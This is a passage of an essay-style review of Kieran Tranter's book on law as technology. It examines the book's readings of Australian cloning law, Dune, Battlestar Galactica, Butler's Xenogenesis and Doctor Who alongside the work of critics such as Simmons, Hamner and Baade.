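# Kieran Tranter's Living in Technical Legality: Science Fiction and Law as Technology

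## The book's argument and its first case, the law on cloning

*Living in Technical Legality: Science Fiction and Law as Technology* (2018) is a book by the Australian legal scholar Kieran Tranter. It belongs to law and humanities, a field whose scholars study law through literature, film and philosophy. Tranter argues that modern law is itself a technology, an instrument made to control the world, and so belongs with machines and laboratories rather than standing outside them as their regulator. He calls the resulting condition technical legality, in which the people law governs are also technological beings because their bodies, work and relationships already depend on technical systems. Tranter asks how anyone can live well in this condition, and he looks for answers in science fiction.

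### Origins, plan and method

Tranter trained in science as well as law, and taught at Griffith University in Queensland when he wrote the book. He moved to Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in 2019. According to QUT, he holds the Chair of Law, Technology and Future and is founding general editor of the journal *Law, Technology and Humans*. The book grew out of his 2010 doctoral thesis at Griffith. Thomas E. Simmons (2019), reviewing the book for the *Journal of Science Fiction*, traces the thesis to panels in Helsinki and Baltimore with William MacNeil, who later supervised it. Simmons also sees a clear influence from MacNeil's *Lex Populi* (2007), which treats popular culture as jurisprudence, or philosophy of law.

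Part I, "Technical Legality", explains what technical legality is in three chapters on cloning law, Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels and the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. Part II, "Living in Technical Legality", is about conduct and uses Octavia Butler's *Xenogenesis* trilogy for the ordinary legal subject, *Doctor Who* for the lawyer and the film *Mad Max 2* for the legal scholar. The book ends with a short coda on deserts. In an essay for Griffith's news site, Tranter reduced the plan to two questions: what it means to be a technological being, and how such a being can live a worthwhile life.

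Few of these works contain a courtroom. Simmons remarks that *Star Trek* has few lawyers and that courtroom dramas on Mars are rare. Tranter writes of the "general lawlessness of science fiction", a phrase Everett Hamner quotes in *Law as Monstrous Technology*, a review for *Science Fiction Studies*. Tranter reads a story for its assumptions about who may command, who counts as a person and what law is for, and has little interest in how novelists portray trials. He thinks those assumptions are easiest to see when no statute or judge distracts the reader. In *The magnitudes of law and science fiction*, Tranter (2024) later described this kind of reading as the most precise of three zones in which law and science fiction intertwine.

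The method is risky because a critic who can find law where none appears can find it nearly anywhere, and little in a novel can show that the critic is wrong. The first chapter avoids much of this risk because it deals with a real cloned sheep and real statutes, so readers can check its claims against a public record.

### Dolly and the imagined future

Chapter 1 opens with *Code* (1999), in which the American constitutional lawyer Lawrence Lessig argued against the belief that the state could not control the internet, or should not try. Lawyers mostly remember *Code* for the idea that software regulates conduct much as law does, but Tranter is more interested in how it talks about the future. The publisher's summary of the chapter, *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* (2021), describes Lessig's tone as prophetic and full of hypotheticals. After Lessig, the future seemed the natural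 focus for lawyers who think about technology.

Tranter finds the same orientation among legislators, who moved from "what is" to "what could be" in their response to Dolly the sheep. In February 1997 newspapers reported that scientists in Scotland had produced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Nobody had cloned a human being, but legislators, health departments, law reform commissions and bioethics centres treated Dolly as, in Tranter's phrase, "a future that must be stopped". Over the next few years the anxieties and hopes spread from reproductive cloning, which would produce a child, to therapeutic cloning, which produces an embryo for research or treatment, and to embryonic stem cells.

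Tranter argues that the picture of that future came from the "clone canon", the stock of stories and images about copied people. Hamner quotes the strongest version of the claim, that "science fiction provided the content through which Dolly was transmuted into law".

Tranter had been working towards this argument since the early 2000s. Tranter (2002), in *Terror in the Texts*, read American "golden age" science fiction alongside the law of outer space. In both he found a promise of abundance through technology, which he calls cornucopia, and a persistent fear of dystopia. He proposed the cyborg, a being part human and part machine, as a better image to think with. Tranter (2007), in *Nomology, Ontology, and Phenomenology of Law and Technology*, then gave the name "speculative jurisdiction" to the way lawyers who write about technology claim authority over the future, much as a court claims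 authority over a territory. They do this by supposing that a technology will develop in a certain way and then offering evidence that the supposition is reasonable.

His 2011 article *The Speculative Jurisdiction*, in the *Griffith Law Review*, applied the idea to three bodies of legal writing, on early space technology, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and virtual worlds. Tranter argued that in each, science fiction supplied the images that made the lawyers' forecasts plausible and justified their writing about the subject at all. He wanted lawyers to keep speculating, but to notice their sources and use them better so that they could deal with the contingency of technological change.

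Those three literatures show a habit among legal writers. The Australian record on cloning offers a harder test, which is whether a legislature ever enacted what a novelist imagined. *'The machine runs itself'* (Goding and Tranter, 2021) follows that record across 23 years. Some newspapers responded to Dolly, the cloned sheep, by raising the prospect of copies of the vilest characters in history. In 1998 the health minister asked the Australian Health Ethics Committee for a report, and by December a working group of five had recommended a ban on reproductive cloning, national regulation of embryo research and continued monitoring of therapeutic cloning. A parliamentary committee chaired by Kevin Andrews reviewed that report. In 2002 Parliament passed two Acts that prohibited human cloning and the creation of embryos for any purpose except pregnancy, but allowed research on surplus IVF embryos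 under licence. In 2005 a committee under the former judge John Lockhart recommended licensing scientists to carry out therapeutic cloning, and Parliament agreed the next year. A third review, in 2011, recommended keeping the arrangement.

People did express alarm about cloning in the vocabulary of science fiction before the minister asked for a report. But the working group wrote in numbered paragraphs, with footnotes and a glossary, and circulated its draft to scientists and ethicists. It held no public consultation because it saw an existing consensus against human cloning. If novels and films shaped the Acts, they seem to have done so indirectly, by making politicians want a law. Committees produced the provisions, so it is hard to accept that science fiction supplied "the content".

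The bans can also be explained more simply, by safety. A speaker at the conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) argued that safety was the decisive objection to human reproductive cloning. Somatic cell nuclear transfer, the technique used to create Dolly, was inefficient and risky, and on this view the risk, together with public opposition, arguably made the debates about identity and dignity moot. Legislators could ban cloning as dangerous without drawing on science fiction. But safety explains only part of the Australian law. The 2002 Acts also covered embryos that nobody intended to implant, where safety matters little. Much of the dispute was about the moral status of the embryo, a religious and philosophical question that owes little to science fiction or laboratory risk.

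The same speaker pointed out that scientists may soon be able to clone people by other means, for instance from reprogrammed skin cells, and that many countries' bans do not cover such techniques. This supports Tranter's argument, since legislators who were thinking of another Dolly banned the technique used to create her.

### The Frankenstein myth

Tranter finds an older plot, which he calls the Frankenstein myth, behind the clone stories. In it, technology is a monster, humans are vulnerable, and law is the rescuer. The first two roles come from Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which the scientist Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature, recoils from it and loses control of it. In 2007 Tranter observed that the novel contains no institution able to check the scientist, "no Inquisition or Royal Society", and treated the rescuer as something lawyers add. In the Griffith essay, he drew the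 lesson from the novel itself. The creature turns murderous because its maker denies it guidance and care, so rules and nurture might have made it a benefit to humanity. On either reading, the myth's moral is that people should manage technology early, not that they should reject it.

The 2007 article uses a paper on nanotechnology by the American law professor Glenn Reynolds as a worked example. Reynolds notes that society has barely considered the research, sets out possible benefits and harms, and then spends most of the paper on legal responses. He considers prohibition, restriction to military use, and a mixture of guidelines and licensing, and chooses the last. Tranter does not dispute that choice, but is interested in the roles in Reynolds's account: researchers who overlook the wider context, an ambiguous creation, a vulnerable public, and a lawyer who chooses how to restrain the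 creation. According to Hamner, the book extends this pattern to Sputnik.

Tranter's (2009) blog post *Stories of Autonomy, Technology and Law* helps explain why lawyers so readily trust law to rescue people from technology. He distinguished two origin stories. In one, tool use made humans what they are and law came later as a supplement, so law is always trying to catch up. In the other, which descends from Hobbes and Locke, a social contract founded law and society, and technology followed once people had enough peace to study the world. Anyone who believes the social contract story will expect law to be able to control technology, since law came first. Tranter's example is Francis Fukuyama's call for law to save humanity from biotechnology.

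Tranter's own argument begins when he turns from the monster to the rescuer. Someone who calls on law to stop cloning treats law as an instrument for bringing about one future and preventing another. Instruments are tools, and Tranter describes a tool in the Griffith essay as knowledge combined with materials to help humans act in the world, which makes it technology. Asking law to save humans from technology is therefore asking for more technology, and in the terms of the myth "the monster has won". In the 2007 version, which is more exact about the roles, the lawyer takes Victor's place as the technician, and law becomes a second monster, a power beyond good and evil that does good only when somebody directs it well.

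Tranter expected two complaints. The first was that the irony is interesting in theory but superfluous to practical policy. On this point he cited Kierkegaard, who held that irony sets limits and so grounds a practical, engaged life. The second was that law, if it is a technology, was domesticated long ago and is as familiar as the car. Tranter answered that the car was the world's eleventh leading cause of death in 2002. That is a good answer to complacency about familiar tools, but he assumed that law is a tool of the relevant kind.

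### From instrument to technology

Law easily counts as technology under Tranter's definition. A cloning statute combines legal knowledge with paper, offices and licence forms, and people use it to get things done. Recipes, calendars and currencies count too. Cloning is also a technology in a narrower sense. Nuclear transfer acts on cells regardless of what anyone believes about it, whereas a ban on nuclear transfer works only through people who accept the ban or fear the penalty.

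A fellow contributor to the 2009 blog, commenting on Tranter's post, made a stronger argument for the same conclusion. The contributor asked, "What if law IS a technology?", and argued that legal systems fit the sociologist Jacques Ellul's definition of technique, and even the philosopher Don Ihde's narrower one, which requires some physical artefact. This is better than the argument from instruments because it relies on definitions that something could fail to meet. In reply, Tranter welcomed the sociologist Bruno Latour's description of law as a "modest technology", but warned that the idea has another heritage in Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who served the Nazi regime, for whom technological law is pure power without constraint. The claim that law is technology is easy to accept in Latour's modest sense, though it then changes little, but it needs a good deal of proof in Schmitt's more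 alarming sense.

Using law to save people from technology is ironic only if law shares whatever made cloning frightening. Brakes are technology too, and nobody finds it ironic that they save people from cars. For Tranter, the shared feature is indifference to ends, because he thinks modern law will serve any purpose its controller picks. This claim about who controls law and what binds them does not follow from law being a tool, so Tranter argues for it separately, through the theory of sovereignty and Martin Heidegger's philosophy of technology.

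There is also a gap between how people think of law and what law is. In the Griffith essay, law "becomes regarded as technological" when people are anxious about the future. Anxious people therefore see law as an instrument, and they could be mistaken. In 2007 Tranter came close to calling this view a mistake when he complained that scholarship built on the Frankenstein myth reduced law to technology and so missed the complexity of their relations. By 2018 he was himself describing modern law as technology, and asking how to live with it.

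The later study of Australian cloning law can be read as an attempt to fill this gap with evidence. Goding and Tranter argue that the lawmaking was itself technical. Experts used an inquiry to turn a conflict over values into recommendations that legislatures enacted, and a few years later the process began again. They count 24 people on the most important committees. The Lockhart review received 1,035 written submissions, but its members conceded that they were short of time, and critics found that it favoured experts and organised groups.

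The Andrews committee is an awkward case for this argument because its members were elected politicians and it held public forums in Melbourne and Canberra. Goding and Tranter reply that its report followed the ethics committee's plan and referred to the earlier report 161 times. The agreement on substance is good evidence, but the count is weaker evidence because the committee's task was to review that report. Goding and Tranter limit their finding to a description of one sequence of lawmaking in one country, and say it may reflect something peculiar to Australia.

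If they are right about that sequence, "law is technology" adds something to the ordinary view of law as a tool, in which citizens and their representatives settle on an end and then use law to achieve it. In the Australian story, the process of making law has come to determine much of what the law is for. Technical legality also departs from the ordinary view because a tool normally has a user who stands apart from it, and Tranter denies that people stand apart from technology in this way.

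It is less clear how much of law the thesis covers. Cloning suits it unusually well because the case consists entirely of statutes, licences and committees. The thesis deliberately excludes custom. The 2007 article describes the old English common law as an oral tradition that claimed to date from time immemorial, in which judges declared the law and did not make it. In Tranter's history, law became an instrument once its validity came from a sovereign's act of making it, because the sovereign could then remake it. He therefore speaks of modern law, though custom survives in modern legal systems.

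Adjudication fits less easily into Tranter's account of law as technology. He lists leaving the courts to develop the law case by case among the techniques available to policy makers, and it may well look like one to officials in a ministry. But a judge who has to decide what a contract or a constitution already requires is doing something else, at least on most judges' account of the job. Rights fit even less easily, since their purpose is to limit the ends that law can serve. Tranter has little faith in them. In 2007 he grouped rights with constitutions and the separation of powers as chains that liberal thinkers put on Hobbes's sovereign after they had created it, and he held that talk of rights breaks a person into abstractions that do not preserve biological life. But a court that strikes down a statute for violating a right has limited what the legislature can do with law, and neither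 the cloning case nor the Frankenstein myth gives a reason to think that limit is an illusion.

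## Dune and Battlestar Galactica: sovereign power, robots and the human

Tranter doubts that courts and rights can limit modern law because he thinks it rests on a sovereign with power over life and death. He argues this in chapter 2 through Frank Herbert's six *Dune* novels (1965–1985). In chapter 3 he turns to the television series *Battlestar Galactica* and to the humans who need rescuing in the Frankenstein myth. If both readings succeed, neither the rescuer nor the victim in that myth is outside technology.

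### Dune and the sovereign

Herbert's story takes place in a far-future empire of noble houses that depends on spice, a drug that makes travel between the stars possible and comes only from the desert planet Arrakis, also called Dune. The emperor orders the Atreides family to take over the planet, then secretly helps their enemies destroy them. Paul, the family's fifteen-year-old heir, escapes to the Fremen, a desert people who come to revere him as a prophet. Spice lets him see the future, though imperfectly. He wins the throne by defeating the emperor and threatening to destroy all spice production. By the second novel, his followers have waged twelve years of holy war across the galaxy, which he foresaw but could not prevent. His son then rules as a tyrant for thousands of years.

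Literary critics have found messiahs, politics and ecology in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. According to the publisher's summary of the chapter, *Dune, Modern Law, and the Alchemy of Death and Time* (2021), Tranter thinks these readings share the theme of illusory control. Critics concluded that Herbert recommended self-care and withdrawal from public life. Tranter replies that Herbert's heroes are public figures, and he looks to them for a theory of sovereignty.

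Tranter takes the outline of that theory from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power live in fear of violent death and escape it by agreeing to obey a sovereign. For Hobbes, law is what the sovereign commands, and it does not bind the sovereign. Tranter joins this to legal positivism, the view that a rule is law because an authority made it, whether or not it is just. The chapter's main image is a Dune sandstorm that strips the flesh from law as technology and exposes its bones, which are sovereignty and positivism. The storm then wears away sovereignty too, leaving only death and time.

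Death's role is easier to see than time's, because Hobbes's subjects obey out of fear of death and Paul rises by killing. The German legal scholar Björnstjern Baade (2023) writes in *The Law of Frank Herbert's Dune* that Tranter dates Paul's sovereignty from the first time he kills, in a duel with a Fremen named Jamis. Time matters because anyone who uses law as an instrument is trying to shape the future, as the Australian Parliament did when it banned clones that nobody had made. Paul cannot stop the war his own followers fight, even though his ability to foresee events should make him better at shaping the future than any parliament. Hamner quotes Tranter's conclusion that *Dune* shows "just how monstrous law as technology is".

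But a story about a galactic emperor cannot show that modern states have a sovereign of this kind. Tranter reads *Dune* as a contribution to legal theory rather than an analogy for it, so the theory has to hold outside the novels. Most constitutions divide power so that nobody occupies the position Hobbes described. Carl Schmitt's answer is that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, the emergency in which the state suspends ordinary law. On this view, constitutional limits last only as long as someone with the power to lift them leaves them in place. Schmitt therefore gives Tranter a reason to think that a court's power over a legislature is an illusion, which the cloning case did not. The reason is not conclusive, because constitutions that governments break in emergencies may still limit them the rest of the time.

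Schmitt is also dangerous to rely on. He complained that liberal states could not identify their enemies, and looked for political myths that would free them from this weakness. Nazism came to embody those myths. *Xenogenesis and the Technical Legal Subject* (2021), the publisher's summary of chapter 4, calls the resulting world "abhorrent". *Dune* has the elements of a similar myth in its chosen leader, hardened warriors and holy war. Herbert meant it as a warning, and Baade quotes his theory that "superheroes were disastrous for humans". But Tranter's account of law gives a reader who just enjoys Paul's victory no reason to heed the warning. If all law rests on a ruler's power over death and time, law gives no basis for judging one ruler worse than another. Tranter concedes, in a line from chapter 4 that Hamner quotes, that there are "no rules or measures for 'good' myths against 'bad'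 myths".

### Baade's reply

Baade finds law nearly everywhere in the *Dune* novels and compares the ways people use it. In the old empire, the great houses treat it cynically. When Paul's father takes over Arrakis, he eliminates 259 agents of the rival house, has his men forge certificates of allegiance in their names, and confiscates their property, insisting that it be "entirely legal". The Fremen follow harsh customs in earnest, and their leaders obey them too. Under Paul's government, the two legal cultures mix. *Quamdiu Se Bene Gesserit, or, a legal historian's view of Dune*, a 2021 University of Bristol blog post, also finds plenty of law, including a Great Convention among the houses, legislation, imperial orders and Fremen custom.

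Baade answers Tranter directly on only one point. Tranter wrote that "there is no real sense of law-making" in *Dune*, and Baade says the sheer presence of imperial and Fremen law refutes this. It doesn't quite, because a society can have a great deal of law without being shown making any. Baade gives better evidence elsewhere in the article, where Paul issues an order forbidding a constitution and a Fremen assembly changes the rule for choosing leaders. Baade does not address Tranter's larger claim that law is technology.

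The two readings conflict most sharply over the duel with Jamis. Jamis invokes a Fremen rule that entitles him to test Paul in combat. Stilgar, the Fremen leader, wants to prevent the fight but accepts that he has no right to. When Paul wins, he becomes responsible for Jamis's widow and two sons. Rules force Paul to fight and bind him afterwards, whereas Schmitt's sovereign decides when rules cease to apply. A better example for Tranter would be Paul's later refusal to follow the custom that a new leader must kill the old one, in this case Stilgar. Paul does set a rule aside there, but he has to argue for the change before a crowd that tells him, "We'll say what's to change!"

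Law constrains Paul even at the height of his power. He marries the old emperor's daughter, whom he does not love, to take the throne lawfully. When he goes blind, he walks into the desert, where the Fremen abandon their blind. Tranter could reply that Fremen law is custom, which his thesis about modern law does not cover, and that the great houses keep their Convention out of fear. Any house that uses nuclear weapons against people can expect the others to obliterate its planet. Baade accepts that the houses are afraid, but points out that they also care about honour and that no single house can change the rules at will.

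Baade agrees with Tranter, whom he cites, that control over the future is a central theme. He traces Paul's despair to Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, in which supposedly great men are "history's slaves". The evidence that Herbert borrowed from Tolstoy is circumstantial, although Herbert knew the book well enough to retell it as a haiku at a convention in 1965. Baade mainly objects to Paul's conclusion that trying is useless because he cannot control everything. Paul's priests are soon sentencing historians to death without telling him. When a priest stands trial for treason, Stilgar prosecutes him and also acts as his counsel, while Paul's sister presides. Baade thinks independent judges and lawyers could have prevented some of this. The same objection applies to Tranter, because a legal limit can be worth having even if it sometimes fails.

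Baade's method is good at finding rules and procedures, and a reader can check his examples against the novels. But he judges Herbert's universe by the modern rule of law, which Tranter wants to question. Tranter asks what makes people obey the rules at all, and in doing so passes over scenes in which rules restrain the powerful.

### Battlestar Galactica and the emergency

Tranter discusses the remake of *Battlestar Galactica* by Ronald D. Moore and David Eick, which began with a miniseries in 2003 and ran as a series from 2004 to 2009. He regards the 1978–79 original as "essentially a *Star Wars* rip-off". In the remake, humans built intelligent robots called Cylons as slaves. The Cylons rebelled, withdrew under a truce, and came back forty years later to destroy the human colonies with nuclear weapons. About 50,000 people escape in a fleet protected by the warship Galactica. Its commander,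 William Adama, shares power uneasily with Laura Roslin, a junior member of the government who becomes president because nobody above her has survived. Some Cylons now look exactly like humans, and a few of them believe they are human.

As Simmons observes, Battlestar Galactica begins as a straightforward Frankenstein story in which monsters turn on the people who made them. Tranter argues that its main subject changes from politics in the first two seasons to metaphysics in the last two, specifically the question of what humans and machines fundamentally are.

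Tranter (2007) had already written about the politics of *Battlestar Galactica* in *"Frakking Toasters" and Jurisprudences of Technology*, which covers the series up to 2006 and takes the first part of its title from the characters' insult for the Cylons. Under the heading "Schmitt in Space", he read the fleet as a society living in Schmitt's state of exception, where the military dominates and social order rests on death or the fear of it. Tranter called this the opposite of the rule of law.

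Dalla-Pozza and Paige (2023), two Australian law lecturers, disagree. In *Third Annual Symposium on Pop Culture and International Law*, they accept that the military matters, but argue that the survivors keep as much of the old law as they can. Roslin takes office through the legal line of succession. She refuses to make prisoners mine ice for the fleet's water, because she considers it slave labour, and asks for volunteers instead. When the prisoners riot, Adama's son Lee promises them the election that the constitution already requires. He tells his father that if the fleet throws out the law, "then I'm not a Captain, you're not a Commander". In Battlestar Wiki's *Concurring Opinions Interview with Ron Moore and David Eick*, the makers of the series similarly describe people holding on to democratic forms because these "defined them as a people". Still, the law that gives the commanders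 their legitimacy does not always restrain them, and Adama later declares military rule and deposes Roslin.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben took Schmitt's idea further, arguing that governments now use emergency powers so routinely that the exception has become the norm, and that the state can reduce people to "bare life", biological existence without the standing of a citizen. His model is the camp, such as Guantanamo Bay. Pil and Galia Kollectiv, in *The Political Theology of Battlestar Galactica*, start from Tranter's "Schmitt in Space" and find Agamben's pattern in the series too. The fleet's government bans abortion so that the species can recover, the fleet exploits its workers in the name of survival, and the Cylons put humans in detention camps.

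But the Kollectivs think the story does not fit this pattern because it keeps reversing everyone's position. Humans under Cylon occupation turn to terrorism, and trusted characters turn out to be Cylons. People question emergency measures and win reforms by negotiating, including a union. The Kollectivs object that Agamben traces democracy and dictatorship to the same foundation and so cannot tell them apart. The same objection could be made to Tranter's *Dune* chapter. But Tranter was already using the series against Schmitt in 2007, and the Kollectivs quote his remark that it "shows some of Schmitt's limits". They differ from him more over why the Cylons want children. Tranter pointed to their God's command to multiply, while the Kollectivs see the birth of Hera, who has a human father and a Cylon mother, as an attempt to create through love someone who belongs to neither side.

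The third season ends with the treason trial of Gaius Baltar, a scientist who collaborated with the Cylons. Lee Adama tells the court that the fleet has become "a gang" that wants to load its shame onto one man, and the court acquits Baltar. *What a Glorious Moment in Jurisprudence*, an article in *Law, Culture and the Humanities*, examines how the people in court use rhetoric to frame justice, set a precedent and restore an order based on community. Unlike "Schmitt in Space", this approach captures the fact that the court let Baltar live after hearing an argument, when killing him would have been easy and popular. But Lee also admits that the fleet has been breaking its own rules to survive, which is close to how Tranter describes it.

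### From identity to technology

Tranter himself moves past Schmitt by turning to the characters. Schmitt writes about the sovereign in the abstract, but viewers of the series know the man who gives the orders and the people who obey him. *Battlestar Galactica, Technology, and Life* (2021), the publisher's summary of chapter 3, describes this as the point at which "the public becomes personal". The question changes from who rules to who someone is, and with a Cylon the answer decides whether the person is a shipmate or an enemy.

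In a passage from "Frakking Toasters" reproduced by the blog Flicker Fusion (2010), Tranter argues that the series' apparent equality between men and women is "undercut by a violent emphasis on biology". Its best-known pilot, Starbuck, was a man in the 1978 version and is a woman in the remake, and nobody in the fleet finds a woman in that job strange. But the abortion ban treats women as a means of reproduction, and so do the farms where the Cylons try to breed hybrids. Biology also fails to distinguish humans reliably from Cylons, whose flesh is manufactured but who can have children with humans. What looked like a natural essence depends on technology. In 2007 Tranter called the result "techno-humanity" and offered it as a direction for legal thought.

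The final episode, broadcast in 2009, let Tranter make the argument more strongly. The survivors reach Earth, decide to live without technology and send their ships into the sun. The story then jumps 150,000 years to the present day and reveals that Hera is "Mitochondrial Eve", the woman from whom everyone alive descends through an unbroken line of mothers. Everyone alive today is therefore part Cylon. The Frankenstein myth needs a human victim who is different from the monster, but this ending makes humans and Cylons relatives. Hamner quotes Tranter's conclusion that "it seems that all that remains is technology".

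The ending does not fully support that verdict. People with a Cylon ancestor can also have many human ones. And if Cylons can fall in love and raise children with humans, a viewer might reasonably conclude that they were people all along, which would expand the idea of the human without destroying it. The episode also closes with film of real robots. The A.V. Club's *Battlestar Galactica*, a scathing review of the finale, interprets this as a warning that the cycle could happen again. If so, the Frankenstein myth survives to the last scene. The reviewer does agree with Tranter that giving up technology was futile, since people would only invent it again.

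### Heidegger and life after the end

Tranter explains the collapse of the human through the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used "Enframing" to name the way modern technology makes everything appear as a resource. A river becomes a supply of power for a turbine, and a worker becomes a human resource. Enframing is a way of seeing and arranging the world, "a mode of ordering" in Tranter's phrase, quoted by Simmons, and machines are only its most visible products. For centuries, Western metaphysics had separated humans, who act and understand, from the things they use. Once people also appear as resources, the separation fails, and technology, in Tranter's words, "occupies the very essence of humanity". The Cylons illustrate this because they begin as equipment and become ancestors of modern humans.

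A second abstract of the chapter, also titled *Battlestar Galactica, Technology, and Life*, describes Heidegger's account as one in which technology consumes humanity and leaves an empty shell. Tranter disagrees, pointing to the series, where people go on living, choosing and forming attachments after the difference between human and machine has gone. He calls this technological Being-in-the-world, adapting Heidegger's term for how people exist through involvement with things and with one another, before they stand back to observe. For Tranter, that involvement continues inside technology, and there is no earlier, purer state to recover. He finds support in Donna Haraway, the theorist of the cyborg, and in the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who developed Haraway's ideas.

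Tranter's break with Heidegger is smaller than the abstract makes it look. Heidegger also thought that the danger of technology might contain a "saving power", which people could find through art and reflection on technology. Tranter disagrees mainly about where to look, and expects people to find ways of living well in the networks of machines, bodies and relationships they already inhabit.

A television series cannot prove that life with technology will have meaning, but Tranter makes a better argument in his Griffith essay. Humans untouched by technology, if they ever existed, disappeared long ago, perhaps with the first stone tools, and people have found meaning in their lives ever since. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks technology as such destroys human life, but a weaker reply to worries about a particular technology, since people who adapted to tools and steam engines may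 not be able to adapt to everything.

Simmons complains that technological Being-in-the-world is "never fully explained". The idea is clearest when read as denying that people must either recover a lost human nature or give up acting for themselves. Tranter adds that people need myths to guide what they make of the world, and that they have a responsibility for becoming, which is a duty to answer for the results. He needs that duty because the Cylons were also remaking the world when they set out to exterminate humanity.

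## Xenogenesis, Doctor Who and Mad Max 2: how to act within technical law

Responsibility for becoming means that people must answer for the world they help to make, but it leaves open what kind of world they should make. Tranter has to settle this in Part II without appealing to anything outside technology. In 2007, Tranter cited Schmitt's complaint that modern law belongs to an "economical-technical apparatus" indifferent between "a silk blouse and poison gas". Someone who believes in God, natural law or a fixed human essence can condemn the gas on that basis. Tranter gave up such standards by concluding that both law and humans are technological, so he needs another way to reject the myths that Schmitt admired.

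*Xenogenesis and the Technical Legal Subject* compares the fear of a wholly technological world to "grey goo", the imagined disaster in which tiny machines turn everything into copies of themselves. Tranter has already used *Battlestar Galactica* to answer that fear, arguing that life goes on "without metaphysical guarantees". To deal with the poison gas, he still needs to explain who acts in this world and what could make their actions good.

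### Nodes and structured agency

Tranter calls a person a node in the network, a bodily place where biological, legal, technical and cultural networks meet. A nurse, for example, has a body with its own medical history, a contract, a professional registration, a login for the hospital's software and a native language. On Tranter's view, no real nurse exists apart from these things. The networks restrict what she can do, but she could not treat patients without them. In the Griffith essay, Tranter contrasts this with older accounts in which humans have a fixed nature that gives them rights. A node changes over time and is "less a discrete 'entity' and more a 'possibility'".

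He finds two dangers in this idea. One is that the networks might settle everything in advance and leave the node no choice. Many employees already feel this way when surveillance, automated systems and performance reviews govern their work, and Tranter sums up their experience as "The computer says no". He calls the feeling "understandable but false", because the networks are complex and rarely force a person into a particular action. People still have structured agency, a limited but real capacity to act with purpose. He avoids the word "autonomy" because it suggests total freedom. But his claim depends on how much freedom people have, and a warehouse worker whose scanner times every task may have little choice except to quit.

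The other danger is that people have choices but no reason to prefer one to another. If acting is good in itself, posting hateful abuse in a rage is as good as posting something kind. Tranter responds that nodes tend to connect with one another, and that this tendency can supply values. He works out what this means for three kinds of node: the ordinary legal subject, the lawyer and the legal scholar.

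### Xenogenesis and the legal subject

Octavia Butler's *Xenogenesis* trilogy (1987–1989) begins after a nuclear war has killed most of humanity. The Oankali, aliens who live by trading genes with other species, rescue the survivors and keep them asleep on a living spaceship. About 250 years later, they wake Lilith Iyapo and train her to lead a group of humans back to a restored Amazon rainforest. In return, the Oankali want to have children with the humans. They have made the humans infertile and will let them reproduce only with Oankali partners, because they believe that humans will destroy themselves again if left intelligent and hierarchical. Lilith hopes that her group will learn what it can and run away. Instead, she has hybrid children.

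The trilogy has almost no recognisable law, and Hamner quotes Tranter's claim that this absence "is precisely what makes Xenogenesis a text of technical legality par excellence". The Oankali rarely need to issue commands because they can change bodies directly. Their rule is an extreme form of biopower, Michel Foucault's term for power over the life and bodies of a population. Hobbes's sovereign controls people by threatening to kill them, whereas the Oankali cure Lilith's cancer, strengthen her body and decide when she will have a child. Australian embryo law uses the same kind of power on a much smaller scale, since scientists need a licence to experiment on a surplus embryo.

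Lilith's children also illustrate natureculture, Donna Haraway's term for a world in which nature and culture cannot be separated. Each child has five parents, two human and three Oankali, and its body is shaped by both biology and Oankali policy. The chapter's abstract, also titled *Xenogenesis and the Technical Legal Subject*, describes the legal subject as "a blob of natureculture" and a point where biopower operates.

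Tranter uses Butler's novels to question two familiar pictures of law. Liberals think people have an essential humanity that carries rights, so the subject is free and the sovereign is constrained. Authoritarians think the sovereign is free and the subject constrained, and they treat people as material to be "modified, deleted, and reprogrammed", a phrase Hamner quotes. Butler's critics divide similarly. Some think genes determine what her characters are, while others think culture can reshape what genes provide. Tranter rejects the choice between the two pictures. Lilith's world is "malleable, yet also rigid", and she is "neither free nor constrained".

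The plot makes this apparent paradox fairly concrete. Lilith cannot undo what the Oankali have done to her, but she can still decide how to treat the frightened humans she wakes, what to teach them and how to raise her children. In the second novel, her son Akin lives among humans who refuse to join the Oankali, and then persuades the Oankali to let humans settle on Mars and have children of their own. Akin succeeds because he belongs to both peoples and understands each, which is a good example of structured agency. But he also needs rulers who will listen to him, which many real legal subjects lack.

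Butler's trilogy also helps to show what a feminist approach to law and technology would look like, a question Tranter raised in the comments on *Stories of Autonomy, Technology and Law*. He observed that most post-apocalyptic stories follow Hobbes and depict people as violent animals once government and machines have gone, whereas much feminist science fiction assumes caring, community and responsibility, supported by technology. His chapter on Lilith can be read as a partial answer, because it looks for agency in personal and everyday life rather than in a contract that strangers make out of fear. However, Butler's version of care is much less comfortable than the one he described in 2009, because colonisers provide most of it.

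### Doctor Who and the lawyer

Some nodes have more power over the networks than others. *The Doctor and Technical Lawyering* (2018), the publisher's summary of chapter 5, warns against imagining nodes as identical units, like the people machines use as batteries in *The Matrix*. People belong to different networks, so they have different powers and responsibilities. Lawyers can use the law network to change other people's lives, and Tranter offers them the hero of the BBC series *Doctor Who* (1963–1989 and 2005 onwards) as a "myth-ideal".

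The Doctor is an alien Time Lord who travels through time in a blue police box and regenerates in a new body when close to death. Tranter compares lawyers to the Doctor, and in the grandest version, which Hamner quotes, becoming a lawyer is "a calling to be a lord of time and death". The comparison relies on his argument in the *Dune* chapter that modern law ultimately works on death and time. Lawyers do handle both, often in routine ways. A will lets a woman decide who gets her house after she dies, and a limitation period ends a claim after a set number of years. Lawyers also make and break networks when they form a company or arrange a divorce. Tranter thinks that they must remain somewhat alien to the people they serve, and he calls the lawyer a "somewhat sad clown-trickster".

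*Mad Max and Mapping the Monsters in the Networks* (2018), the publisher's summary of chapter 6, lists "memory, technical doing, and holding off" as the ways the Doctor exercises responsibility. A lawyer might similarly remember what earlier decisions did to people, act with skill, and sometimes decline to use a power the law provides. The 1975 serial *Genesis of the Daleks* has an example of holding off. The Doctor can destroy the Daleks, his worst enemies, at the start of their history, but hesitates because he doubts he has the right to wipe out a species.

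*Out of Time*, a book on death and resurrection in the series, gives this reading some support. It also describes the Doctor as a trickster with an ambiguous relationship to time and death, and notes that those who pursue immortality and utopia are usually his enemies. The Doctor is therefore a better model for lawyers than Paul in *Dune*, who sees the future and tries to control it.

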